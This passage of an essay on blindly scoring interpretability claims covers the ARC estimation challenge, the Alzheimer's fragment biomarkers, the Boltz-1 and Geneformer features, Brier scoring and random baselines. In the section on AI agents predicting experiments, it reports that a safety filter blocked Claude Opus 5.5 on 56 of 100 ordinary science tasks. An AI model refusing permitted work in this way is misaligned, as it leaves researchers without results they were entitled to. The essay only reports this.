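| Budget per network (arithmetic operations) | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The organisers expected the best methods to avoid sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* had reported that, for wide networks, estimates made without running the network were more accurate than sampling. But AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by the entrant jamesrahenry (2026), describes how another team investigated why. The team took a formula that tracks the units' averages and how they vary together, and replaced its approximations with the true values. The formula would still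 have come only about fifth, so better approximations alone could not have made it win.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, so that formulas would be more competitive. CASP can choose among the structures that laboratories offer, but it can't redesign a protein to suit a method. Changing the networks is reasonable if the aim is to develop formulas, but a win for formulas in Phase 2 would not show that they work on deep networks, where they lost.

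The prizes reflect the same aim. Phase 2 offers $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic contribution. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center will use its own discretion to reward the method that most improves understanding, and is less interested in heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. A method can produce an accurate number without an explanation that a person can follow, so the organisers still need human judgement to reward such explanations.

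Entrants also found ways to chase the score. According to jamesrahenry, some tuned their programs to the 50 public test networks, which were an unusually easy set, and the organisers removed two entries from the top of the public ranking that no published technique could explain. Phase 1 entries also ran on 50 private networks, as the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* confirms. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating Phase 1 privately when it opened Phase 2, so the public ranking was provisional. It promised to decide the Phase 2 score prizes on networks that no entrant has seen. The organisers can generate as many of these networks, and so as many hidden answers, as they like.

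However, a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no discoveries. The centre hopes to adapt the winning methods to networks at each step of training, but nobody yet knows how well that will work.

### Reviewing findings after publication

Most published explanations concern networks with no planted answer. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that experts should keep reviewing such findings after publication. They start from a disagreement about networks that learn group operations, a family of calculations that includes modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed conflicting mechanisms for the same behaviour, and both papers passed peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) showed that each paper was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared.

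Small choices can cause such conflicts. In activation patching, a researcher alters an input, restores one component's original value and measures how much of the original output returns. Suppose restoring component A raises one patient's predicted risk from 50% to 73%, while restoring component B raises another's from 95% to 99%. A matters more in percentage points, by 23 to 4. But many researchers measure the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale B matters more, by 1.65 to 0.99. A reader who sees only the headline result may not know which scale the researcher used.

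Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across social media, forums and private messages. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might encourage them to do work that rarely leads to a paper.

The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as repeating an analysis on a random network to check that the finding disappears. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, the system would mark down every claim that depended on it and alert the people following those claims.

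Lan and colleagues answer the objection that formal standards could stifle new methods by proposing minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. They also argue that practical success isn't enough proof, because people must first define success and check that the test represents real use. Their larger problem is that the platform doesn't yet have the many active users it needs. The dispute over group operations is mixed evidence for the platform, because ordinary publication resolved the dispute, though not until 2025.

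Continuous review is also not a blind test. Reviewers see the claim and the evidence together, and if they all find the same wrong explanation convincing, there is no hidden answer to check it against. One advantage over a contest is that reviewers can examine a claim about a real network rather than one built for the test.

### Why failure should count

None of these tests can show that a claim is true of the world. The hospital researcher might find every planted trojan, describe exactly how her network uses winding veins, satisfy every reviewer and still be wrong about patients.

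People who favour these tests can accept this and reply that there is little reason to trust a method's claims about the world if it fails them. A method that can't find a trigger someone planted may well be wrong about a medical network too, and organisers could spend their money on more promising claims.

Suppose 40% of claims based on correct descriptions of a network are true of patients, but only 5% of claims based on wrong descriptions are. If a method describes networks correctly 30% of the time, 15.5% of its claims would be true (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05). For a method that is correct 90% of the time, 36.5% would be true. Organisers would have to pay for about 6.5 experiments per true claim with the first method and 2.7 with the second.

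The saving depends on those invented rates. A wrong description can still lead to a true claim if the researcher unknowingly fills the gaps with sound medical knowledge. If 35% of claims from wrong descriptions were true, the two methods would produce true claims at rates of 36.5% and 39.5%, and screening the methods first would hardly be worth the effort. Screening also assumes that a method that does well on planted answers will do well on patterns a network learned from ordinary data. Until someone tests the same methods on both, a poor result on planted answers is a good reason to put a method lower in the queue for experiments, but not to exclude it.

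## Can claims from internals be scored on a common scale?

CASP's assessors can add up a group's results because groups predict the same kind of thing, a structure, for nearly every target. Claims that researchers read out of networks vary much more. Three recent studies of biological networks led to claims about the blood of Alzheimer's patients, the amino acids in proteins, and the effects of silencing a gene in a cell. An assessor could have scored part of each, but in different units.

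### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a biology company, trained a network called Pleiades on these fragments and other human DNA, including the methyl groups (small chemical marks) attached to it. Prima Mente then built a classifier that uses Pleiades's internal values to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying networks' internals, describes how it looked for what the classifier relied on.

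Probes recovered a fragment's length and methylation from the internal values. A sparse autoencoder and gradient attribution then traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation but not to fragment length.

Goodfire then tested the idea without the network. For each of 354 regions of the genome, its researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments below a certain size. That gave 2,478 candidates, far too many for a training cohort of 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The researchers drew 100 resamples of the cohort, selected useful candidates in each, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90. They fitted a simple statistical model using these 11 and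 tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort.

They scored how well it ranked patients above people without the disease. Their metric, AUROC, is the same as CAGI's AUC, so guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they put two kinds of measure from earlier research through the same selection procedure.

| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
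| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three together | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

An assessor could accept 0.78 as a valid score, because none of the 25 people were used in the selection. But its interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and overlaps heavily with the intervals for the older measures. Every model was tested on the same 25 people, so the assessor would want an interval for the difference between two models, which might be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

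The model scored 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62) on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the measures might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. However, a model that failed on new data for some technical reason would also score about 0.5.

Goodfire cautions that fragment length may reflect the disease or only correlate with a confounder, something other than the disease that differs between patients and controls. *Liquid Biopsy in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of blood tests for cancer, lists three confounders in fragment data: age, inflammation and clonal hematopoiesis, in which the descendants of one mutated stem cell make up a growing share of the blood. Patients and controls in the training cohort were well matched for age and sex. The test cohort differed from the training cohort in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis, and possibly in how laboratories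 handled samples. An assessor could compare only patients and controls of similar age, and require the model to beat a prediction from age alone.

Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way. One possible source of data is SANDBOX, a British study of dementia diagnosis. MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025) reports that Prima Mente sponsors the study, which is enrolling 1,000 patients. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that 15 sites use Pleiades in the study, and repeats the claim about fragments without new data. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* lists "epigenetic markers" among the blood tests but does not mention fragment length. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* lists its site as still being set up, with a start date of September 2026.

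If an assessor received the 11 measures and their weights before seeing any diagnoses, a study of this size could give a much clearer answer. With 40 times as many people and a similar mix of cases, the interval would be about √40, or 6.3, times narrower, shrinking from 0.39 to about 0.06. The test would also be harder in one way, because SANDBOX recruits people whom doctors have referred to memory clinics, so many of those without Alzheimer's will have memory problems from other causes.

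### Features in a structure predictor

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, an openly available network that predicts protein structures. They wanted to turn descriptions of its features into statements a computer could check.

They began with 141 features that respond fairly rarely. For each one, a language model tried to pick out an intruder from among four short stretches of protein in which the feature had responded. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the model was right at least half the time for 17 features. But a simple rule that only compared the highlighted amino acids did slightly better overall than the model, by 36.3% to 34.3%, so the model's result shows less than it might seem to.

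The language model separately wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, for example, that it responds to amino acids that hold a zinc ion. Jedryszek and Crook split each description by hand into two claims, one about the type of amino acid and one about its context. Before calculating any results, they matched the context to a category in SwissProt, a curated protein database, or to a computed label for the local structure.

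All 17 claims about amino-acid type held. That was to be expected, since the language model had seen which amino acids the feature responded to. Sixteen of the descriptions also made a testable claim about context, and 11 of these held. To decide, Jedryszek and Crook calculated an enrichment:

enrichment = share of the feature's amino acids in the named context / share of the comparison group in that context

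A claim held if the whole 95% interval for the enrichment lay above 1. The result depends on the comparison group. Histidines and cysteines, which Jedryszek and Crook treated as the zinc-binding types, make up about 4.4% of the amino acids in the study. If only these two types bound zinc, a feature that responded to every histidine and cysteine would look about 23 times enriched at zinc sites (1/0.044), even though it would not distinguish histidines that bind zinc from those that don't.

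Jedryszek and Crook therefore compared each feature's amino acids only with others of the type named in the description. Four features that seemed to mark zinc sites had enrichments of 23 to 79 against all amino acids and 6 to 13 against histidines and cysteines, which is still large. A feature that supposedly marked prolines at the boundaries of structures no longer passed. It responded to 86.5% of all prolines, so it could hardly favour those in any particular place, and its enrichment against other prolines was 0.94.

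The count of 11 successful claims out of 16 gives equal weight to very different results. The claim that a feature marks glycines in loops had an enrichment of only 1.13, while a claim about a histidine in a sequence pattern called HRD had an enrichment of 114. Two of the five failures rested on four and seven amino acids in the claimed context, so they are better described as undecided. Some parts of the descriptions were not scored. For example, the data had no category for the part of a protein that crosses a cell membrane, so the claims that mentioned it went unchecked.

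The HRD claim also raises the question of what baseline a feature should have to beat. HRD stands for histidine, arginine and aspartate, three amino acids in a row. The feature responded to the histidine in 9 of the 23 places where this pattern occurs. A text search for the letters HRD would find all 23. The claim holds as a description of what the feature responds to, but it would score no points in a contest that required entrants to improve on existing knowledge.

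The database was public, and the language model had been shown some of its entries when it wrote the descriptions. Jedryszek and Crook repeated the checks without the proteins the model had been shown, and no verdict changed. A blind assessment could go further by using unreleased structures. It would also avoid some problems with incomplete annotations, since a zinc ion usually shows up in a measured structure.

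### Gene networks and gene silencing

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two networks each trained on measurements of gene activity in at least 30 million individual cells. He extracted 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they overlapped with a known group, such as the genes involved in cell division, more than expected by chance. They did for 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's.

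Such a match shows that the genes belong together, but not that the network has learned which genes control which others. To test that, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment in which researchers had silenced genes one at a time. He fed the measurements to Geneformer and checked which features changed. Of the 100 silenced genes, 92 changed at least one feature. Forty-eight of the 100 coded for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes, but the features that changed corresponded to the factor's known targets for only 3 of these.

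Kendiukhov had set 30% as his criterion for success, and 3 out of 48 is 6.2%. He then trained new autoencoders on cells from more tissues, in case the original training data had too little variety. The best result was 5 out of 48, which he takes as evidence that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the true share might be higher, but it would have to be much higher to meet the criterion.

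*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) deleted one feature at a time and recorded which later features became stronger or weaker. From the genes associated with each pair of linked features, it predicted whether silencing one gene would raise or lower the activity of another. It could check 282,250 gene pairs against the silencing experiment.

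The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of the pairs. Pairs supported by both networks did only slightly better, at 57.3%. The predicted effect sizes had a correlation of just 0.038 with the measured sizes, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Kendiukhov concludes that the networks mainly record which genes are active together and don't reliably predict the effect of silencing one.

He compares the 56.4% with a coin toss, but even that small lead might disappear against a better baseline. Depending on the network and the cells, between 65% and 89% of the links were ones in which deleting the first feature weakened the second. Suppose that 80% of the predictions for genes were for a fall in activity, and that 60% of the measured changes were falls. (Both figures are invented.) Predictions made with no idea of which genes affect which would then be right

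0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

or 56% of the time. Someone who predicted a fall for every gene would be right 60% of the time. An assessor would therefore need to know how often the measured changes were falls before giving the claim any credit.

### Four forms of answer

These claims, and the hospital researcher's claim about winding veins, can take four forms.

| Form of answer | Example | What an assessor can compare |
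|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no property | This histidine binds zinc. | A yes or no for each item |
| Ranking | Patients with Alzheimer's score higher on certain measures of fragment length than people without it. | The predicted and actual order |
| Quantity | Silencing gene A cuts the activity of gene B by 40%. | The predicted and measured number |
| Mechanism | Gene A switches on gene B, which switches off gene C. | Only the predictions that follow from it |

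Yes-or-no properties, rankings and quantities can be scored on the same scale if entrants state probabilities. For a ranking, entrants must give a probability for each item, such as the chance that each person in the cohort has Alzheimer's. For a quantity, they could give the chance that it exceeds each of several thresholds, such as the chance that gene B's activity falls by more than 20%, 40% or 60%. Every answer then becomes a list of true-or-false statements, each with a probability.

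This conversion can penalise a good ranking. Suppose a pattern of fragments triples the odds of Alzheimer's. In a cohort where half the people have the disease, someone with the pattern has odds of 3:1, or a probability of 0.75. In a clinic where 10% have it, the pattern raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. A team that learned its probabilities from the cohort would be far too confident in the clinic, even if it ranked the patients just as well. Organisers could prevent this by telling entrants how common the disease is among the people in the test. They could also publish the AUROC separately.

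Claims about mechanisms are harder to score. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how a vague claim about a network can be made testable. Its weakest example is the claim that neurons which respond to particular features are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what would make it false. A somewhat better version predicts that such neurons exist, though they might exist without mattering. The next predicts that deleting them will make the network less accurate. The strongest predicts how the loss of accuracy will vary with how selective the deleted neurons are, and what would happen if a rival explanation were right.

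The hospital researcher could improve her claim in the same way. "Blood vessels are central to kidney disease" is too vague to be proved wrong. She could test the claim that patients with kidney disease have winding veins, but it might hold because older people tend to have both. A stronger version predicts that the risk of disease rises with the amount of winding among people of the same age, including those with normal blood pressure. If high blood pressure causes both the winding and the disease, the prediction should fail for people with normal blood pressure.

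*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets similar conditions for claims about what causes a network's faults. Researchers need a stable part of the network to act on, effects they can predict, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many descriptions of mechanisms don't yet meet these conditions, and an assessor would have to either send such an entry back or turn it into predictions on the team's behalf. If the assessor wrote the predictions, the score would depend partly on how well they captured the team's claim.

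Assessors lose information when they reduce even a well-stated mechanism to predictions, because different mechanisms can make the same predictions. Suppose one team thinks dying brain cells release short DNA fragments in Alzheimer's patients, while another thinks the fragments come from immune cells during inflammation. Both teams predict more short fragments in patients than in healthy people, so both get the same score on that comparison. To separate the two explanations, the organisers would need to test people who have inflammation but not Alzheimer's, or identify which cells the fragments came from. Even if the first team did better on those tests, a third mechanism might still explain the results.

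A prediction's score can also hide which part of a mechanism was right. A team might claim that gene A switches on gene B, which switches off gene C, and so predict that silencing A will make C more active. If A does switch on B, but B switches on C, then silencing A will make C less active. An assessor who measured only C would give the team no credit, although half of its mechanism was correct. Organisers could ask for a prediction about each step, if someone has measured them all.

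### Scoring an invented round

For answers in the form of probabilities, a standard choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of items, pᵢ is the stated probability for item i, and oᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1.

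Suppose a team has found a feature that it thinks marks zinc-binding amino acids. The organisers hold several unreleased protein structures and count an amino acid as binding zinc if one of its atoms lies within 3 angstroms of a zinc ion. The team runs the network on the proteins' sequences, and the feature responds to 20 histidines and cysteines. The team gives each a 0.6 probability of binding zinc.

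The baseline, here 0.06, is the share of all histidines and cysteines that bind zinc. Both numbers are realistic. Jedryszek and Crook's figures for their zinc features imply that about 5% of the histidines and cysteines in their proteins lay at annotated zinc sites, compared with 33% to 70% of those each feature responded to.

When the organisers open the structures, 11 of the 20 amino acids turn out to bind zinc.

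| | 11 that bind zinc | 9 that don't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, 0.6 each | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (11 × 0.16 + 9 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.25 |
| Baseline, 0.06 each | (0.06 − 1)² = 0.8836 | (0.06 − 0)² = 0.0036 | (11 × 0.8836 + 9 × 0.0036) / 20 ≈ 0.49 |

The team's score is roughly half the baseline's. If the assessors had used the frequency of zinc binding among all amino acids as the baseline, that frequency would have been lower than 0.06 and the baseline would have done slightly worse. The team would then have got some credit just for knowing that zinc usually binds to histidine and cysteine.

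The Brier score also rewards a team for stating what it really believes. Suppose that the true chance that an item binds zinc is p and the team states q. With probability p the item binds zinc and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The team can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. It can only control (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Many other scoring rules lack this property. If assessors used the unsquared distance between the probability and the outcome, a team that believed something was 55% likely would expect its best score by calling it certain.

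| Probability stated when the true chance is 0.55 | Expected squared error | Expected plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.488 | 0.544 |
| 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.495 |
| 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.490 |
| 0.90 | 0.370 | 0.460 |
| 1.00 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

Stating a probability of 0.60 when the true probability is 0.55 brings almost no scoring penalty, but stating 0.90 brings a large one. This matters for claims from internals because a researcher who has found a striking feature may be tempted to overstate her confidence in it.

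A prize for the best score can again tempt teams to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose two teams enter a contest with a single claim that has a 60% chance of being true. One states 0.6 and the other states 1. If the claim is true, the honest team scores 0.16 and its rival gets the lower, better score of 0, so the rival wins 60% of the time. Over many such claims the honest team should do better, since its expected score is 0.24 and the rival's is 0.40. Organisers should therefore be reluctant to name a winner from only a few claims.

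### Where the choice of items matters

A team that gave all 20 amino acids a probability of 0.5 would also have scored 0.25. But the feature picked out these 20, more than half of which bind zinc, from a population in which few do. The score doesn't fully reflect this because it covers only the amino acids that the feature responded to.

Suppose instead that the organisers score all 400 histidines and cysteines in the structures, and that 13 of the other 380 bind zinc. The team has no special information about those 380, so it gives each the baseline probability of 0.06. Its score over all 400 is about 0.045, compared with 0.056 for the baseline and 0.25 for the coin toss.

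The coin toss now does far worse than the team, but the team's lead over the baseline has shrunk. The team's score is 21% lower than the baseline's, compared with 49% lower on the 20 amino acids alone, because the feature missed more than half of the amino acids that bind zinc. The 49% measures how far a biologist can trust the feature when it responds, and the 21% measures how much it helps her find zinc sites generally. Organisers would have to decide before the round which of these to measure.

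The number of items can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Several amino acids usually hold each zinc ion, so the 20 might come from only five or six sites. If the feature is right about one amino acid at a site, it will probably be right about the others. For this reason, Jedryszek and Crook resampled whole proteins rather than single amino acids when they calculated their intervals.

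### Comparing claims about different things

To compare the zinc claim with one about genes or patients, assessors could use the improvement over a baseline:

improvement = 1 − (Brier score of the claim / Brier score of the baseline)

The zinc claim scores 1 − 0.25/0.49, or about 0.49, on its 20 amino acids. For Kendiukhov's gene pairs, a forecaster who gave every predicted direction a probability of 0.564, the fraction that proved correct, would have had a Brier score of 0.564 × 0.436, or 0.246. A probability of 0.5 for every direction gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the forecaster's score on the zinc claim's scale would be 1 − 0.246/0.25, or about 0.016.

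The two numbers now have the same units, and they support the sensible conclusion that the zinc feature was much more informative about its subject than the links between genes were about theirs. But both numbers depend on the baseline. If 60% of the measured changes in gene activity were falls, a baseline that gave every fall a probability of 0.6 would score 0.24. The claim about genes would then have an improvement of −0.025, which is worse than making no claim. Similarly, if a program designed to find zinc sites gave 0.9 to each of the 11 amino acids that bind zinc and 0.1 to each of the other 9, it would score 0.01, and the feature would look poor by comparison.

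Assessors can choose a strong baseline for claims about proteins because biologists have built many programs that predict protein properties, but the only baseline for a new sign of kidney disease in the eye may be the patient's age and blood pressure. A team could therefore get a high score by working on a subject that few people had studied. The organisers might want this, since unexplored subjects are a reasonable place to look for discoveries, but the high score wouldn't show that the team was better at reading networks.

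Assessors also have to decide how much each claim should count. Kendiukhov tested 282,250 pairs of genes, while Goodfire tested its model on 25 people. If assessors pooled every prediction, Goodfire's claim about Alzheimer's would have almost no effect on the total. They could average the scores within each claim first, but teams might then split one idea into ten claims to get ten times the weight. A limit on the number of claims per network would help prevent this, as CASP's limit on groups per laboratory discourages near-identical entries.

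No formula can decide how much a true claim matters. A new early sign of Alzheimer's would matter more to most people than a new way to spot zinc sites, however well each did against its baseline. Organisers could leave such judgements out of the score and rank claims only against others that answer the same question, as CASP does when it ranks complexes separately from single proteins. For claims about mechanisms, they could publish the score of each prediction alongside experts' written assessment of which steps the results support and which rival explanations remain.

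## Would a correct prediction vindicate the reading of the internals?

A good Brier score doesn't show where a team got its probabilities. Suppose a researcher predicts that winding veins in the eye are an early sign of kidney disease, and sealed hospital records confirm it. She may have learned this from her network's internals. She may also have remembered a paper on damaged blood vessels in kidney patients, edited photographs and watched the network's predicted risk change, or simply been lucky. If the records had instead refuted her claim, she might still have described the network correctly.

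### Four combinations

| | The claim about patients is true | The claim about patients is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The description is faithful** | The network uses winding veins, and they are an early sign of kidney disease. | The network uses winding veins, but the link was an accident of one hospital's records. |
| **The description is unfaithful** | The network estimates age. Winding veins happen to be an early sign anyway. | The network reacts to the colour cast of a camera, and winding veins mean nothing. |

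A blind score can show whether the claim about patients is true, but not whether the researcher read the network correctly. Testing her reading requires experimenting on the network or, less directly, checking whether her method can find planted answers. Organisers could also ask her to submit a sealed prediction of how the network will respond when they straighten the veins in a set of photographs. A computer could check that prediction within minutes, but the claim about patients can't be checked until the hospital data arrive.

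A confirmed claim is still some evidence for the description behind it, but the evidence is weaker the more often wrong descriptions also lead to true claims. Under the invented rates used earlier, 30% of descriptions are correct, and 40% of the claims based on correct descriptions are true. If only 5% of claims based on wrong descriptions are true, a confirmed claim raises the chance that its description is correct from 30% to 77% (0.12/0.155). If 35% of them are true, the chance rises only to 33% (0.12/0.365). A refuted claim lowers the chance to 21% in the first case and 28% in the second, so it is only weak evidence against the description.

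A reading of the internals can predict better than chance and still be wrong about the network, as work on gene networks shows. Geneformer, like most language models, has attention heads, which set how much the network draws on one gene in a cell when it processes another. Some researchers have treated these settings as a map of which genes control which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used them to predict which genes would change activity when experimenters silenced another gene. The AUROC was 0.70, so an assessor who compared the map only with guessing, which scores 0.5, would have given it credit.

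But plain correlations between the genes' activity also scored 0.70. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell, without considering which gene had been silenced, scored 0.88. Kendiukhov then switched off the 50 of the 324 heads that best matched known cases of gene control. This hardly changed the score, although switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly. In another type of cell, attention scored 0.75 and correlation 0.66, but ranking by variability scored 0.87.

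### How far agents get without the internals

Organisers need to know how often an entrant could be right without examining a network's internals. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from tests of AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, write code and run scientific software. The agents read descriptions of real laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine and predicted the results. The 100 public tasks were based on 85 recent papers, and the 16 private tasks on unpublished experiments. An agent had up to eight hours per task and was not allowed to look up the study. None of the tasks required reading a network's internals, though some agents ran ESMFold, a network that predicts protein structures.

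An agent didn't have to predict exact values. It ranked a group of experiments from the lowest result to the highest, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each yields. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which for a group without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of experiments and d is the difference between an experiment's predicted and measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. If an agent ranks four experiments and swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

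Tu and colleagues tested 13 set-ups of 12 models. After adjusting for some set-ups completing fewer tasks, the best average on the public tasks was 0.478, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That figure is based on only 44 of the 100 tasks, because Anthropic's safety filter blocked the model on the other 56. Among set-ups with a score on every task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at medium effort had the best average, 0.431. The median across all scored runs was 0.40, which corresponds to putting about 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

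The public scores are a poor guide to how predictable experiments are in general. Tu and colleagues chose 71 of the 100 public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from GPT-6 Astra's scores in pilot runs. This may also have distorted the comparison between Astra and the other models. They didn't use model scores to choose the private experiments, and no agent could have found those results online. On the 16 private tasks, 12 of the 13 set-ups did significantly better than random rankings. Eleven had scores on at least nine tasks, with averages from 0.206 to 0.405. But the private tasks come from only four series of experiments, and their scores don't show that any set-up is better than another.

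The results also depended heavily on the question. All 13 set-ups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when the agents ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they withstand. A correct claim about conductivity read out of a chemistry network would therefore earn the reading very little credit, because agents already rank conductivity almost perfectly without it. A correct claim about the voltage range would be much harder to explain without the reading.

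The agents agreed with one another more than with the measurements. On average, two set-ups' rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with each other but 0.33 with the measured order. One reason is that the agents tended to assume that a result rises or falls steadily with some condition, such as temperature. Where the experiments differed in such a condition, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed it almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured ones. In a task on six copper-gold electrodes, seven set-ups submitted the same order, which followed the metals' proportions, four submitted the reverse, and all eleven scored about zero.

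Two AI systems may agree only because they share an assumption. This matters for claims from internals because researchers often have a language model label a network's features. The label may come from what the language model learned about kidneys or proteins in its own training, and a second language model that rates the resulting claim as plausible adds little evidence.

### Kosmos and the random signatures

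A claim can also succeed because almost any claim of the same kind would. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) checked for this in three hypotheses about radiation biology from Kosmos, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses. These came from gene-activity data and published research, but the same check would work for a claim from a network's internals.

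One hypothesis from Kosmos was that, in men with prostate cancer, the average activity of 12 genes in the tumour predicts how soon the cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat calculated this average for 248 patients. Its concordance index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher average relapsed sooner, was 0.613, where guessing would give 0.5.

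To test whether these 12 genes were special, Nusrat and Nusrat drew 5,000 random sets of 12 genes from the same data and scored each in the same way. Only 83 of them (1.66%) had a concordance index as high. The hazard ratio was 2.46, meaning that each extra unit of the score multiplied the rate of relapse by 2.46. Although this effect had a p-value of 0.007 in an ordinary statistical test, 37% of the random sets had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the 12 genes mostly reflect how fast the tumour's cells multiply, which many other sets of genes would also reflect.

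The concordance index is probably a fairer measure here than the hazard ratio, which gives the effect per unit of the score. A set of genes whose average hardly differs between patients can therefore have a large hazard ratio and still predict little.

The other two hypotheses concerned cells in the laboratory, and one of them named two separate genes.

| Hypothesis | Correlation found | Random sets or genes that did as well | Nusrat and Nusrat's verdict |
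|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. | −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | False |
| The activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes. | 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group. | 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
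| The average activity of 12 genes predicts relapse. | Concordance 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.66% (37% for the hazard ratio) | Plausible but uncertain |

Nusrat and Nusrat may have been too hard on the claim about DNA repair. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of these give a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance 8% of the time (2 of the 24 orders). With so few cell lines, the data could hardly have refuted the hypothesis, though they don't support it either.

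Nusrat and Nusrat's verdict on CDO1 may be too generous. If 0.39% of genes do as well as CDO1, a search through 10,000 genes would turn up about 39 of them. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on data Kosmos had already used, so Kosmos could have found a gene like CDO1 in these cell lines whether or not the link holds in other cells. Comparing CDO1 with random genes shows whether its result is unusual, but new data would be needed to rule out that Kosmos found it by searching for unusual results.

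### The comparisons a competition would need

To credit a claim to a network's internals, organisers would have to estimate how well entrants could have done without them. Four comparisons would cover the main alternatives to using the internals.

| Comparison | In the hospital example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output alone | Someone edits photographs and watches the predicted risk change. | Anyone who can run the network could have made the claim. |
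| The same team without the weights | The researcher has the same data, papers, time and use of the network, but can't look inside it. | The team's own knowledge and skill produced the claim. |
| Random or shuffled features | Organisers pick other features at random, or deal the feature's values out to the wrong patients. | Almost any feature would have predicted the disease, or the result is chance. |
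| Experts' forecasts | Kidney specialists seal a probability for the claim before anyone opens the data. | The field already expected the result. |

Random features take little effort to test and can do surprisingly well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on language models while holding parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well a computer could explain their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a few features had to identify a known concept. One version was not purely random, since its directions could drift by up to about 37 degrees. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself. In many settings,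 autoencoders trained on the randomised model had features about as easy to explain as those from a trained model.

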